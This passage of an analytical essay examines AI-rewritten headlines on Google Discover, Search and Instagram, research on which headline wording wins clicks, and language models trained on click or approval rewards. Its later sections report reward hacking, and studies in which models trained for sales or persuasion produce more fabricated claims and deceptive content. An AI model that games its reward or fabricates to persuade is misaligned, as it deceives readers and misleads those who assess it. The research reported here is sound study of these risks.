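Google's reply is partly right. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that Google groups several publishers' stories into a "trending topic" on one card, with a label such as "Android Authority +11". Tapping the headline opens a machine summary, and tapping the label opens a list of the stories with their original headlines. But the picture on the card comes from the first publisher named, and tapping it opens that publisher's article. The card looks much like an ordinary story, apart from the label and a missing "Follow" button. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) adds that the headlines often link to just one story. And "Microsoft developers using AI" is very likely a shortened version of The Verge's own headline.

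Drawing on several sites may also have caused some of the errors. In January, Discover showed the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" with a link to a PCMag article that said the claim was false and that other outlets' headlines had been misleading. The model may have picked up the mistake from those outlets and attached it to the article that corrected it. Another card named the company Leia as the maker of a new 3D screen technology but linked to an article about a different company, Visual Semiconductor.

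Jim Fisher, who wrote the PCMag article, told Hollister that the false headline made him feel "icky". He thought Google should use the headline a person wrote or, if it needed a summary, the one publishers already supply to search engines. Hollister compared Google to a bookshop that replaces the covers of the books on display.

Publishers' own headlines aren't always better. Hollister found that Discover had left unchanged a Screen Rant headline advertising a free download of a Star Wars game, when the games company was giving away a single copy. Pixel Envy's *Generative Clickbait, Brought to You by Google and Meta* makes a similar point about search results, where Google's titles tend to be less like clickbait than the originals.

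Google published no figures for its claim about user satisfaction. heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether or how Google measured satisfaction. If there was a live test, Google hasn't said what the control was, how many people took part or how large the difference was. A real gain could also have come from another part of the feature, such as the summary or the list of links, so it would not show that people preferred the machine headlines.

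User satisfaction is also a poor check on accuracy. Someone who reads "US reverses foreign drone ban" and scrolls on has no reason to be dissatisfied, because they don't know that the headline is false. Satisfaction also doesn't measure whether publishers get visits. Google may count a reader as satisfied even if they learned enough from the summary that they never opened the article.

### New titles in search results

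In March 2026, The Verge's *Google Search is now using AI to replace headlines* reported that machine-written headlines had also appeared on The Verge's stories in Google's ordinary search results. Google had replaced "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google confirmed that it was running a "small" and "narrow" experiment that also covered non-news sites, but would not say how small. The results carried no notice that Google had changed the title.

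Google has altered titles in search results for years. One analysis of more than 80,000 page titles found that it had changed 61% of them, and a follow-up put the figure at 76%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search*. Those older changes followed rules. Google might cut off the beginning or end of a long title, or use the headline on the page instead of the title the publisher had written for search engines. The words came from the publisher's page or from links to it, whereas the new Copilot title used a phrase that appeared nowhere in the article.

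Titles made only by cutting words from the original can also mislead. In another Verge headline, the writer reported trying an AI tool for people who want to "cheat on everything" and added that "it didn't help me cheat on anything". Google shortened it to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". Every word came from the original, in the same order, but the cut removed the writer's verdict and made the title read like an endorsement. Google told The Verge that if it launched anything based on the experiment, it would not use a generative model. That would prevent invented phrases like the one about marketing teams, but not careless cuts like this one.

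The stated aim was to match titles more closely to what people search for and to help them engage with web pages. If a title is chosen for each search, the same article could appear under several titles at once, much as Baidu's system shows different headlines to different users. Such a test is hard to observe from outside. When heise online searched from Germany on 22 March, it found both affected stories under their original headlines but couldn't tell whether the test had ended or was running only in other countries or for other users.

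In April, Google told CJR that it had no plans to introduce the feature, though it would run similar experiments in future. It said it runs tens of thousands of live experiments a year. It did not publish the results of this experiment.

People who write headlines for search engines worried about losing control as well as about errors. Louisa Frahm, who directs search strategy at the sports network ESPN, warned that misrepresented facts would lose publishers the long-term trust of their audience. Jessie Willms, who co-founded a newsletter on search for journalists, told CJR that such changes were especially frustrating when so many people already distrust news organisations. Her co-founder, Shelby Blackley of The Athletic, said it felt "like all control is being taken away".

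Tobitt (June 2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that Google's Discover feed in Britain had started to replace some publishers' links with machine summaries of about two sentences. Nicola Agius of the newspaper company Reach found one that grouped 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez's appearance at an Ariana Grande concert. She could open only the People magazine story, although the others had taken different angles and she would have liked to read more than one.

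*Google: Disabled Discover Clicks Were A Bug In An Experiment* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's Rajan Patel said in October that a bug in an experiment had disabled the source links in Discover's summaries, and that Google had turned the experiment off. A count of clicks on those links during the bug would have understated readers' interest in the sources.

The same month, *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google was also hiring for teams that generate AI content for the feed. In November, *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) described an internal plan for a version of Discover that could tell people about events nobody has written about. Such events would have no human headline to serve as a control.

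### Instagram's hidden titles

A week after the first report about Discover, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Generating Inaccurate SEO Bait for Your Posts* revealed that Instagram was writing titles for its users' posts without their knowledge. (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means making pages rank higher in search results.) Çelebi (2025), in *Instagram secretly generates AI headlines for user posts*, explains that the titles and descriptions are in the code of each post's web page and that people see them only in search results, not in the app.

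Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts* gives several examples. The novelist Jeff VanderMeer had posted an untitled video of a rabbit eating a banana. Instagram called it "Meet the Bunny Who Loves Eating Bananas, A Nutritious Snack For Your Pet", which made a video without words appear to give advice on feeding rabbits. When a library in Massachusetts promoted a reading of one of VanderMeer's books, Instagram gave the post a title inviting people to join him on a "Thrilling Beachside Adventure". Sam Chapman, who works for Engadget, had posted about his board game Bloomhunter. Instagram's machine-written description called it Floramino, which is someone else's game.

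Brian Dang, who posts pictures of himself in costume, objected to machine-written titles that advertise people in words they wouldn't use about themselves. He told 404 Media that he would never write such "mediocre text". These titles can make a private person seem to be promoting something, which is a different harm from the damage a false headline can do to a news publisher's reputation.

Instagram's owner, Meta, told Engadget that it had recently begun using AI for these titles, which "helps people better understand the content that was shared", but that the titles might not always be accurate. Users can keep them out of search results only by blocking search engines from their posts altogether, which makes their accounts harder to find.

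Nobody has reported a live test of the titles Meta introduced, though Meta may have run one, since large platforms test many changes. The short-video platform that Zhang and colleagues studied, by contrast, ran a randomised trial and let creators change or reject its titles.

### Stopping a test and checking its result

Wikipedia's editors had far more power over their platform than the other writers had over theirs. The Foundation depends on their unpaid work, and its staff read and answer the forum where they complained. Some editors can also change the whole site's styling, and they discussed using that access to hide the summary box if the Foundation went ahead.

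News publishers had only bad publicity to use against Google, and its effect is uncertain. In December, Hollister thought enough of a backlash would probably stop the Discover experiment, but a month later Google was calling it a feature. The Search experiment ended without a launch after widespread criticism. Google hasn't said it ended the experiment because of the criticism, and it had said from the start that it hadn't approved a wider release.

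Many publishers would lose much of their Google traffic if they left Discover. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of that traffic had risen from 37% to about 68%. Google's documentation on search titles describes no way for publishers to refuse changes either. Instagram users can at least block search engines, but only after finding out that the titles exist.

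The Foundation published its counts, its survey question and the target for its next test, so outsiders can check its claims. They can see that it went well beyond those figures when it said the feature could "significantly benefit readers". Google's claim about user satisfaction may be true, but outsiders have nothing to check it against. Publishers can't easily do their own analysis because they have no tool that shows when Google has replaced a headline. They have to search for their stories by hand, and what they find may differ from what other readers see.

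Google could resolve much of this by publishing a random sample of its machine-written headlines beside the articles they link to, so that outsiders could count the errors. It could also report how often people who saw those headlines opened the articles, compared with a control group who saw the publishers' own headlines.

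## What kinds of wording win clicks

A publisher that keeps whichever wording gets more clicks will, over many tests, publish more wording with the features that attract clicks. Researchers have tried to identify those features from large collections of headline tests, in which people wrote nearly all the headlines. Most of these studies use the Upworthy archive, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation.

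### Negative words at Upworthy

The best-known finding is that negative words attract clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 Upworthy tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 205 million impressions. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before they received these data, so they couldn't present a pattern they found later as a prediction.

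In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate (CTR) by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%, both in relative terms. One negative word would lift the average CTR in these tests from 1.39% to about 1.42%. By the usual rule of thumb, a single test would need about two million impressions per headline to detect that difference. Upworthy, which presented itself as a source of positive news, later wrote that it was surprised the evidence came from its own headlines.

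More words for sadness in a headline raised clicks, while more words for fear or joy lowered them. Each effect was below 1% per standard deviation, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The researchers had expected fear and anger to attract clicks, because earlier studies linked both to sharing. They suggest that clicking differs from sharing because people click in private but share in public, with their reputation in mind.

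Counting words is a crude way to measure tone. In one test, the dictionary counted two positive words in "kind of important", and "pretty" was the second most common positive word in the sample. Mistakes like these are more likely to hide an effect than to create one, and two other dictionaries gave similar results.

A harder problem is that Upworthy randomly assigned whole headlines, not single words. For a story about gay marriage in California, one headline was "WOW: Supreme Court Have Made Millions Of Us Very, Very Happy", and another predicted that people would one day be "embarrassed as hell" that the ban had existed. A test can show which got more clicks, but the headlines differ in almost everything, so it can't show that "embarrassed" was the reason. *Causal text* makes the same point about headline experiments in general. Averaging over thousands of tests helps only if negative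 words don't regularly come with something else that attracts readers, such as a more dramatic angle. So an editor who adds "awful" to the headline about the Eastfield pool can't count on 2.3% more clicks.

Negativity has a larger effect when it targets a social group that readers don't belong to. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* examines negative language and identity language, which draws attention to social groups, in 43,932 Upworthy headlines. Headlines with only negative language had a click rate 4.3% higher, those with only identity language 5.9% higher, and those with both 9.9% higher. Negativity about a group that readers didn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about their own group. If that estimate is right, publishers who select headlines for clicks have a much stronger reason to disparage outsiders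 than to be negative in general.

### Pronouns, length and plain words

Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, used the same archive differently. They formed 24,333 pairs of headlines for the same story, with the same picture, and asked which features distinguished the headline with the higher CTR. Their estimates imply the following chances of winning for a headline that has a feature its rival lacks, if the two are otherwise alike:

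| Feature of one headline only | Chance of the higher CTR |
|---|---|
| "I", "me" or "my" | 56.0% |
| "He", "she", "it" and related words | 55.4% |
| A negative-emotion word | 54.5% |
| "A" or "an" | 53.1% |
| "They", "them" or "their" | 52.3% |
| More characters | 51.8% |
| "You" or "your" | 51.3% (not significant) |
| Easier to read | 50.5% (not significant) |
| A positive-emotion word | 49.0% (not significant) |
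| "We", "us" or "our" | 46.3% |

A model that combined all the features picked the winner 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 58.3% on the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps in CTR. Chance explains some of the misses, as it did when language models picked Upworthy's winners. But these features leave out most of what makes a headline succeed, which is presumably the information it gives about the story.

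Both studies estimate that positive words lower clicks slightly, but the effect is significant in only one. This difference comes mostly from method. Gligorić and colleagues count a narrow win the same as a wide one and record only whether a positive word is present, which discards information.

Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, used thousands of Upworthy experiments to test textual cues drawn from psychology, marketing research and industry advice. The cues affected clicks overall, but not always in the direction that the earlier research and advice predicted.

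*When curiosity gaps backfire* found that, in 8,977 headline experiments, making a headline more concrete raised clicks when the competing headlines were vague but lowered them when the others were already very concrete. Advice to "be specific" would therefore work for only some stories.

The main evidence from a conventional newspaper is about simple writing. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) obtained 7,371 completed tests of 19,926 headlines, which The Washington Post ran between March 2021 and December 2022. They scored each headline for common words, readability, informal style and length. They then compared the simplest and most complex headlines in each test to see whether a larger difference in simplicity went with a larger difference in clicks.

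Simpler headlines tended to win more clicks, but only slightly. The correlation was 0.055 at The Washington Post and 0.022 in 22,664 Upworthy tests. Squaring these figures shows that simplicity accounts for 0.3% of the variation in click gaps between headlines at the Post and 0.05% at Upworthy. Shulman and colleagues argue that small effects matter on a large site. They calculate that a rise in click-through rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would bring the Post more than 200,000 extra readers. Their arithmetic is right, but they chose that rise as an illustration and did not estimate it from the tests.

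The effect of simple wording looked far larger in a survey of 524 people. About 69% of people shown simple versions of certain headlines chose one of them over the control headlines, compared with 44% of people shown complex versions. This figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary live test would show, because the researchers could make the two versions differ sharply, whereas headlines that journalists write for the same story are often about equally simple.

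Simplicity is separate from length. Length made no difference at the Post, and all three analyses of Upworthy found that longer headlines got more clicks. Shulman and colleagues found that more readable headlines did better at both sites. Gligorić and colleagues found no such advantage at Upworthy. Robertson and colleagues found a small one there, but it was no longer significant once they let the effects of emotional words vary from story to story. The evidence for plain wording is therefore stronger at the Post than at Upworthy.

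### Other sites and other readers

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* poses the most serious challenge to the finding about negative words. It analyses more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms, a much wider set of publishers, and finds no average effect of negative language. The effect varied widely between platforms, with negative wording gaining clicks on some and losing them on others. Neither the content nor the structure of the platforms explained the differences.

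Five further experiments, with 8,369 participants, suggest that the effect of negative headlines depends on what readers are looking for. People who wanted credible news suspected that negative headlines were meant to manipulate them, and engaged with them less. People who wanted to enjoy themselves could find the same language more appealing. Upworthy's result can therefore be correct for its own readers but a bad guide for a financial newspaper.

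Other research also finds that effects vary with the setting and the reader. In *Words that work*, mentioning videos or animated images significantly raised engagement in one domain and significantly lowered it in another. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found that individuals differ in how strongly they favour negative news. A headline that does best overall may therefore appeal to some readers and put off the rest.

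This makes it hard to predict how a site's wording will drift. A site that selects text by clicks will move towards the wording its visitors prefer, which may be restrained. A language model that learned its style from Upworthy's winning headlines could get fewer clicks elsewhere.

### Clicks as evidence of what readers want

One simple argument for letting clicks decide is that people click by choice, so if headlines are shown to readers at random and one gets more clicks, it must offer something more readers want. On this view, an editor who overrules them is putting personal taste first. Editors also can't easily predict which headline will win. Shulman and colleagues showed professional writers, many of them journalists, six pairs of Washington Post headlines and asked which headline in each pair had won. The writers averaged 3.09 correct answers out of six, no better than guessing.

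*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) explains that people can judge the quality of news only as they consume it. A click therefore shows that the headline appealed to someone, but it doesn't show whether the article contained what the headline promised. Google's headline "Steam Machine price revealed" could attract many people who wanted to know the price, but the article didn't give it.

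A click can also be an impulse that the reader wouldn't defend on reflection. Someone may click on an insult to their political opponents but, if asked, prefer a news site with fewer insults. The Upworthy archive can't show how often this happens, and Robertson and colleagues caution that their results don't show how readers felt. The 398-platform study found that the same wording can attract or repel people depending on whether they want facts or fun. If a person's response changes with their purpose, a click shows what they wanted at that moment, which may not be what they want from the site in general.

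What people say about headlines sometimes matches what they click. According to *Readers perceive question-based headlines more negatively, study shows*, people in a study by the Engaging News Project reacted worse to headlines phrased as questions than to traditional ones. Upworthy's readers also clicked on question headlines less often. A publisher who records only clicks won't know when the two kinds of evidence conflict.

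Clicks also depend on the display around the text. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) asked 204 people in September 2026 to pick one article from a list of ten, on each of four political topics. They randomised the order of the articles and, separately, the number of likes and shares beside each one. If neither mattered, each position would get about 10% of the clicks. The top article got 17.8% and the bottom one 7.8%. Articles with the highest like counts got 21%, and those with the lowest got 7.2%. Like counts predicted clicks better than how closely the article's politics matched the reader's.

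Participants in that experiment had to choose something, whereas real visitors don't. In a live test of headlines, both versions normally appear in the same place, so the display doesn't favour either. But if a platform uses clicks to rank articles, a headline with a small early lead moves up the page, gets more clicks because of its position, and then seems to be what readers prefer.

A short test also can't detect readers who grow tired of a style and stop coming. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's headlines got fewer clicks as the site aged. The odds of a click were about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in the site's age, but only 1.5% higher for each standard deviation increase in negative words. The researchers suggest that clickbait worked best when it was new. Upworthy's audience and page layout may also have changed, so the decline doesn't prove that readers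 tired of the headlines. But each test compared headlines with one another on the same day, so one headline could win even if all of them were driving readers away.

### Reading time and long holdouts

One answer to these objections is to keep the tests but change the measure. Counting only engaged clicks solves part of the problem, because it excludes readers who leave at once.

The wording that wins seems to change with the measure. A study in the American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) used controlled experiments and data from more than 600,000 reading sessions on 35,000 pieces of content. It found that text that was easy to process kept people reading, as did anxious, exciting and hopeful language, while sad language made them more likely to stop.

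This nearly reverses the pattern at Upworthy, where sad words gained clicks and fearful ones lost them. The studies differ in material as well as measure, because one looked at headlines on a single site and the other at the text of articles. Even so, a sad headline could plausibly win a test on clicks and lose one on reading time. A site that selected for reading time would have less reason to use sad wording and more reason to make its readers anxious. The safest lesson for headline writers is to use plain language, which does well on both measures.

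Neither measure shows whether readers come back. A publisher can test that with a holdout group, a random set of readers for whom the change is withheld over a long period. For example, a news site with 200,000 regular readers could spend six months showing 10% of them only headlines that editors chose without testing, and showing everyone else the winners of live tests. If about 60% of regular readers would normally still be visiting at the end, this design would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point between the groups in the share still visiting.

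A holdout measures the effect of a whole policy, so it can't identify which headlines drove people away. A small site could detect only a very large effect. Readers who change devices or delete their cookies may also end up in the other group, which makes the groups look more alike than they should.

Publishers can't wait six months to judge each headline, so they will still need a quick measure in place of loyalty. Like the model's answers in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, this measure must capture everything about the wording that affects the final outcome. Clicks fall short if a misleading headline attracts readers but then drives them away. Engaged clicks come closer, but they miss a reader who finishes the article, finds that the headline exaggerated, and trusts the next one less.

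There is still little evidence that better measures fix the problem. The reading-time study gives some reason to expect improvement, because it shows that different language does well on a different measure. None of the headline studies followed readers beyond the visit. The Upworthy and Washington Post data contain totals for each headline, not records of individual readers, so researchers can't use them to link a winning headline to later cancellations.

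### Whether headlines become more alike

Advantages too small to see in any one test can add up if writers keep imitating past winners. Suppose 30% of a site's headlines contain a negative word, and a headline with one beats a headline without one 54.5% of the time, as in Gligorić and colleagues' estimates. The site tests headlines in random pairs, keeps the winners, and models the next round on them. After ten rounds, about 51% of its headlines would contain a negative word, and after twenty, about 72%.

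That calculation assumes the advantage stays the same as the style spreads, which it probably wouldn't. The experiments on concreteness suggest that a headline gains by differing from its rivals, and Upworthy's falling click rates fit the idea that readers tire of a formula. Selection could favour variety once most headlines sounded the same. Differences between audiences would also lead publishers to different styles, so headlines might become more alike within each site and less alike between sites.

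If rival newsrooms get suggestions from the same few language models, their headlines could become more alike even without any selection. The trials described earlier provide only weak evidence on this. Baidu's gain in clicks grew after its researchers trained the model to write more varied headlines, which suggests that its earlier suggestions for a given item were too similar. The online retailer's model, however, wrote many more different push notifications than its staff did. Neither company reported whether its messages as a whole became more or less alike in style.

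Live tests seem to provide no direct evidence that repeated selection or shared models make headlines converge. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) uses simulation to study the question. It estimates which features attract clicks and compares a social network where people only pass messages on with one where live tests influence which messages spread. The simulation can show what selection might do, but not what has happened to real headlines.

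Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *The evolution of online news headlines*, tracked features that earlier research had linked to clicks, such as length and negativity, in about 40 million English-language headlines from two decades. Much else changed in that time, including how fast newsrooms publish, so a trend in such data can't be attributed to live tests. Headlines can also all become longer or more negative without becoming more like one another. A more direct study would measure how similar different outlets' headlines about the same events were before and after some outlets adopted machine suggestions, and use the outlets that never adopted them as a comparison.

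## Language models trained on audience response

A live test usually ends when the winning headline goes to everyone, but a company can also use the result to train the model that will write its next headlines. An exaggerated headline that wins one test affects only that story, while a model trained on thousands of such wins may exaggerate on stories that nobody has tested. If insults to outsiders get more clicks, as they seem to have done at Upworthy, the model may learn to write those too.

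This kind of training relies on a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal. A newspaper may want well-informed readers who come back, but train its writing model on clicks. It also can't show readers every text the model produces during training, so a reward model predicts the clicks. The writing model can then score well with text that people click on and regret, or with text that the reward model overrates and few people would click on.

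The second problem resembles the winner's curse, but it comes from a reward model's recurring mistakes rather than from chance. If the reward model overrates exclamation marks, the writing model will learn to overuse them, which will raise predicted clicks but not real ones. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

### How Meta trained its advertising model

Nextdoor mainly used its reward model to choose between finished subject lines. Meta used one to change the model that writes the suggestions in its Text Generation tool for advertisers. Jiang and colleagues built the new version, AdLlama, in four steps:

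1. **Imitation.** They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model and trained it to imitate rewritten adverts. A larger language model had written some of these and contractors the others, following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question".
2. **A reward model.** Advertisers could already enter several texts of their own for one advert while the picture, title and target audience stayed the same. The researchers took about 7 million pairs of these human-written texts, each shown at least 2,000 times, and marked the one with the higher CTR as the winner. The reward model learned to give winners higher scores. A lead of one point means a predicted 73% chance of winning.
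3. **Reinforcement learning.** The writing model produced new versions of adverts, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring text more likely. The aim was to maximise *score − β × drift − α × length*. Drift is how far the model's word choices have moved from those of a fixed reference model. The length penalty is there because the model tended to write longer and longer adverts. The researchers chose β and α to set the weight of each penalty.
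4. **Choosing when to stop.** The scores kept rising, but after a while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. To choose which version of the model to keep, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements.

The fourth step dealt with over-optimisation that people could see. Readers notice repetition at once. To discover that a fluent claim about a product was false, they would have to look the product up, and the paper does not describe anyone checking claims this way.

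The reward model also predicted CTR poorly. Given two texts for the same advert that were not in its training data, it picked the one with the higher CTR about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors are due to random variation in the measured CTRs. If two texts had true CTRs of 3% and 3.15%, and each had the minimum of 2,000 impressions, the worse text would record the higher CTR about 39% of the time.

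Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within each pair to the wording because the rest of the advert was the same. But if the platform showed the two versions to different kinds of people (divergent delivery), the reward model may partly have learned which words get an advert shown to people who click a lot.

Meta trained its reward model only on text that people wrote. *Beyond Quality* (2025) describes an advertising system whose reward model learned from clicks on headlines written by a language model. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar next step for Meta. Each round of training would build on the most successful text from the previous round, so a writing habit that attracts clicks could grow stronger with each round.

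### The trial across advertisers

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. A random half got AdLlama in the tool, and the other half got the imitation model from the first step. Together, the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The p-value is 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from just under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be very small. This estimate adjusts for each advertiser's past click-through rate, industry, budget and other factors. Without those adjustments, the rates were 3.44% and 3.04%, an increase of 13%, which is about twice as large.

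The control was a language model trained only on examples. The model trained on clicks did better, but without human-written text as a control, the trial can't show whether either model writes better adverts than the advertisers do. Advertisers in both groups could ignore the suggestions, and the results include adverts for which they did.

Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variations each, compared with 16.8 in the control group, although they created no more adverts. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. It also complicates the main result, because Meta's system favours the variations that perform best, and having more to choose from could raise the click rate even if AdLlama's text were no better than the control's.

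The paper reports clicks, impressions and the numbers of adverts and variations, but not whether the adverts were accurate, whether more people bought anything, or whether buyers were satisfied. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, which gives some protection against false claims, though some may accept exaggeration if it increases sales.

### Baidu's headlines with and without a check on accuracy

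For Baidu's headline system, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on 8 million pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates. They then rewarded the writing model for predicted clicks, variety, and headlines that a separate model judged faithful to the content.

Removing the reward for faithfulness raised the predicted click score from 11.38 to 12.79, about 12%, but lowered a measure of how well the content supports the headline from 80.17 to 47.32. Removing the reward for variety instead left both figures almost unchanged, so the loss of accuracy came from removing the faithfulness reward.

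The higher click score may be inflated, because it comes from a reward model that the writing model was trained to score well on. Baidu didn't include the unchecked version in its live test, so nobody knows whether real readers would have clicked on it more.

In *RELATE*, another Baidu team (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained an advertising model on predicted conversions, meaning clicks that lead to a purchase or some other action the advertiser wants. The training also penalised factual errors and exaggerated claims. In live use, the share of impressions that led to a conversion was 9.19% higher than with the previous system. Rewarding conversions removes the incentive to attract people who click and leave at once, but it can still reward false claims that lead to sales.

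### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured truthfulness, which Meta's trial did not. The title refers to competitive success that comes with a loss of truthful and safe behaviour. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay true to the source.

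The audience was also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each source, the model in training wrote two messages, and each character chose one and gave reasons. El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most characters preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the characters' reasons.

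A third model, GPT-4o, then judged the messages that each model wrote for about 1,000 new sources per task. For sales pitches, it decided whether the text encouraged or excused conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. In the other two tasks, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. One post, for example, gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78. This definition covers a true figure taken from elsewhere but not a false claim without a number.

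The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split. In the sales task, the simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time. The increases in deception are relative changes in small rates:

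| What GPT-4o flagged | Model and method | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Unsupported numbers in campaign statements | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Unsupported numbers in social media posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |

The first increase amounts to about three more pitches in every 1,000. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and twice flagged the same share before and after training. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, and the increase in the campaign statements is not statistically significant either. The social media result is much stronger. About 49 posts contained unsupported numbers after training, compared with 17 before.

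The sales and election pairs also combine results from different training runs, while the social media figures come from a single run. The 6.3-point sales gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, after which its share of deceptive pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.41%. In the election pair, the 4.9-point gain came from Llama and the 22.3% figure from Qwen.

Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training. After text feedback, the share of posts with unsupported numbers fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the simulated users liked the posts more. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Deceptive pitches and populist language again increased on average. But unsupported numbers did not increase on average in campaign statements, and in social media posts they fell in three of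 the four training runs.

These results show that training a model for approval can make it less truthful even when it is instructed to be accurate. The size of the effect depends on the model, the method and the audience.

### How well a model stands in for an audience

El and Zou checked some of their results in a survey of 38 paid participants, who compared pitches that Llama had written before and after training with text feedback. Participants chose the later version 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated shoppers' 55.9%. However, the survey used only 49 pairs of pitches, and participants spent no money. A real customer can return a product that doesn't match its description, such as a watch case described as silicone but made of something else.

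People also checked GPT-4o's judgements on 100 examples and agreed with it 90% of the time on four of the five questions. Only ten of the examples for each question were harmless, which is too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. When GPT-4o flags only two messages in 100, even a rate of 1% would account for about half of the flags.

Other evidence suggests that language models simulating an audience often mispredict which headline real readers will click. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, took 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with significantly different click rates and tested whether models could pick the more popular one. When asked which headline it would click, a basic version of Qwen3-8B matched the readers' choice 53.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, was right 72.1% of the time when asked which headline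 had the higher click rate.

After training on clicks from earlier Upworthy tests, the same Qwen model reached 86.5%. Before that training, it had favoured headlines with question marks, which Upworthy's readers clicked less often. The simulated shoppers and voters in *Moloch's Bargain* may likewise have rewarded wording that real people would ignore. Simulated users can also be too easy to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that they were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the models.

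The score of 86.5% shows that a model can learn a lot from a publisher's old tests about what gets clicked, though it isn't comparable with the 57% for Meta's reward model, because Jung and An used only pairs with a clear winner. A writing model trained against such a predictor would probably win more clicks than AdLlama did, but if misleading text gets clicked, the model would learn to write that too.

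### Training for persuasion, and ways to restrain it

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating El and Zou's work. It uses a courtroom game based on records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model acts as the prosecutor and gets a fixed list of evidence. Another acts as a juror and, after each of three arguments, gives the probability that it would convict. Because the evidence is fixed, invented facts are easier to identify than in an open debate.

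The training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for moving the juror towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models brought the probability of conviction to an average of 59% before training and 96% afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The model also fabricated more in two games it hadn't trained on, one about selling a house and the other about nutrition.

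Some of the fabrication seems to have been error rather than deceit. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, the trained models were worse than the untrained ones at recognising them as false.

The researchers tried several remedies:

- **Instructions and good examples.** Listing the forbidden tactics and training first on honest arguments reduced misconduct, but the benefit faded as training for persuasion went on.
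- **Practice at spotting fabrications.** This made the models almost perfect at identifying invented claims, but they used forbidden tactics about as often as before.
- **Penalties.** Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic, together with instructions, cut the number of tactics per case by more than half. Adding honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, raised the reduction to 72% for the smaller prosecutor and 61% for the larger.

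The penalties also reduced the gain in persuasiveness. Without the honest examples, the prosecutors moved the juror about 26% further than before training, whereas rewarding persuasion alone had produced gains of 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. The penalties worked better against pressure tactics than against false or distorted claims.

The same model acted as the juror, identified the forbidden tactics during training and counted them at the end. A prosecutor could therefore have learned to avoid the tactics that model detects, so an independent judge might find a smaller improvement.

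A simpler approach for headlines is to leave the writing model unchanged and guide its choices as it writes. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) uses one guide model to favour engaging wording and another to discourage clickbait. The second guide model was trained to recognise clickbait using neutral headlines that a language model had exaggerated. It may therefore detect an exaggerated style more reliably than a false statement in a calm one, such as the false Google Discover headline "US reverses foreign drone ban".

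### The flattering version of GPT-4o

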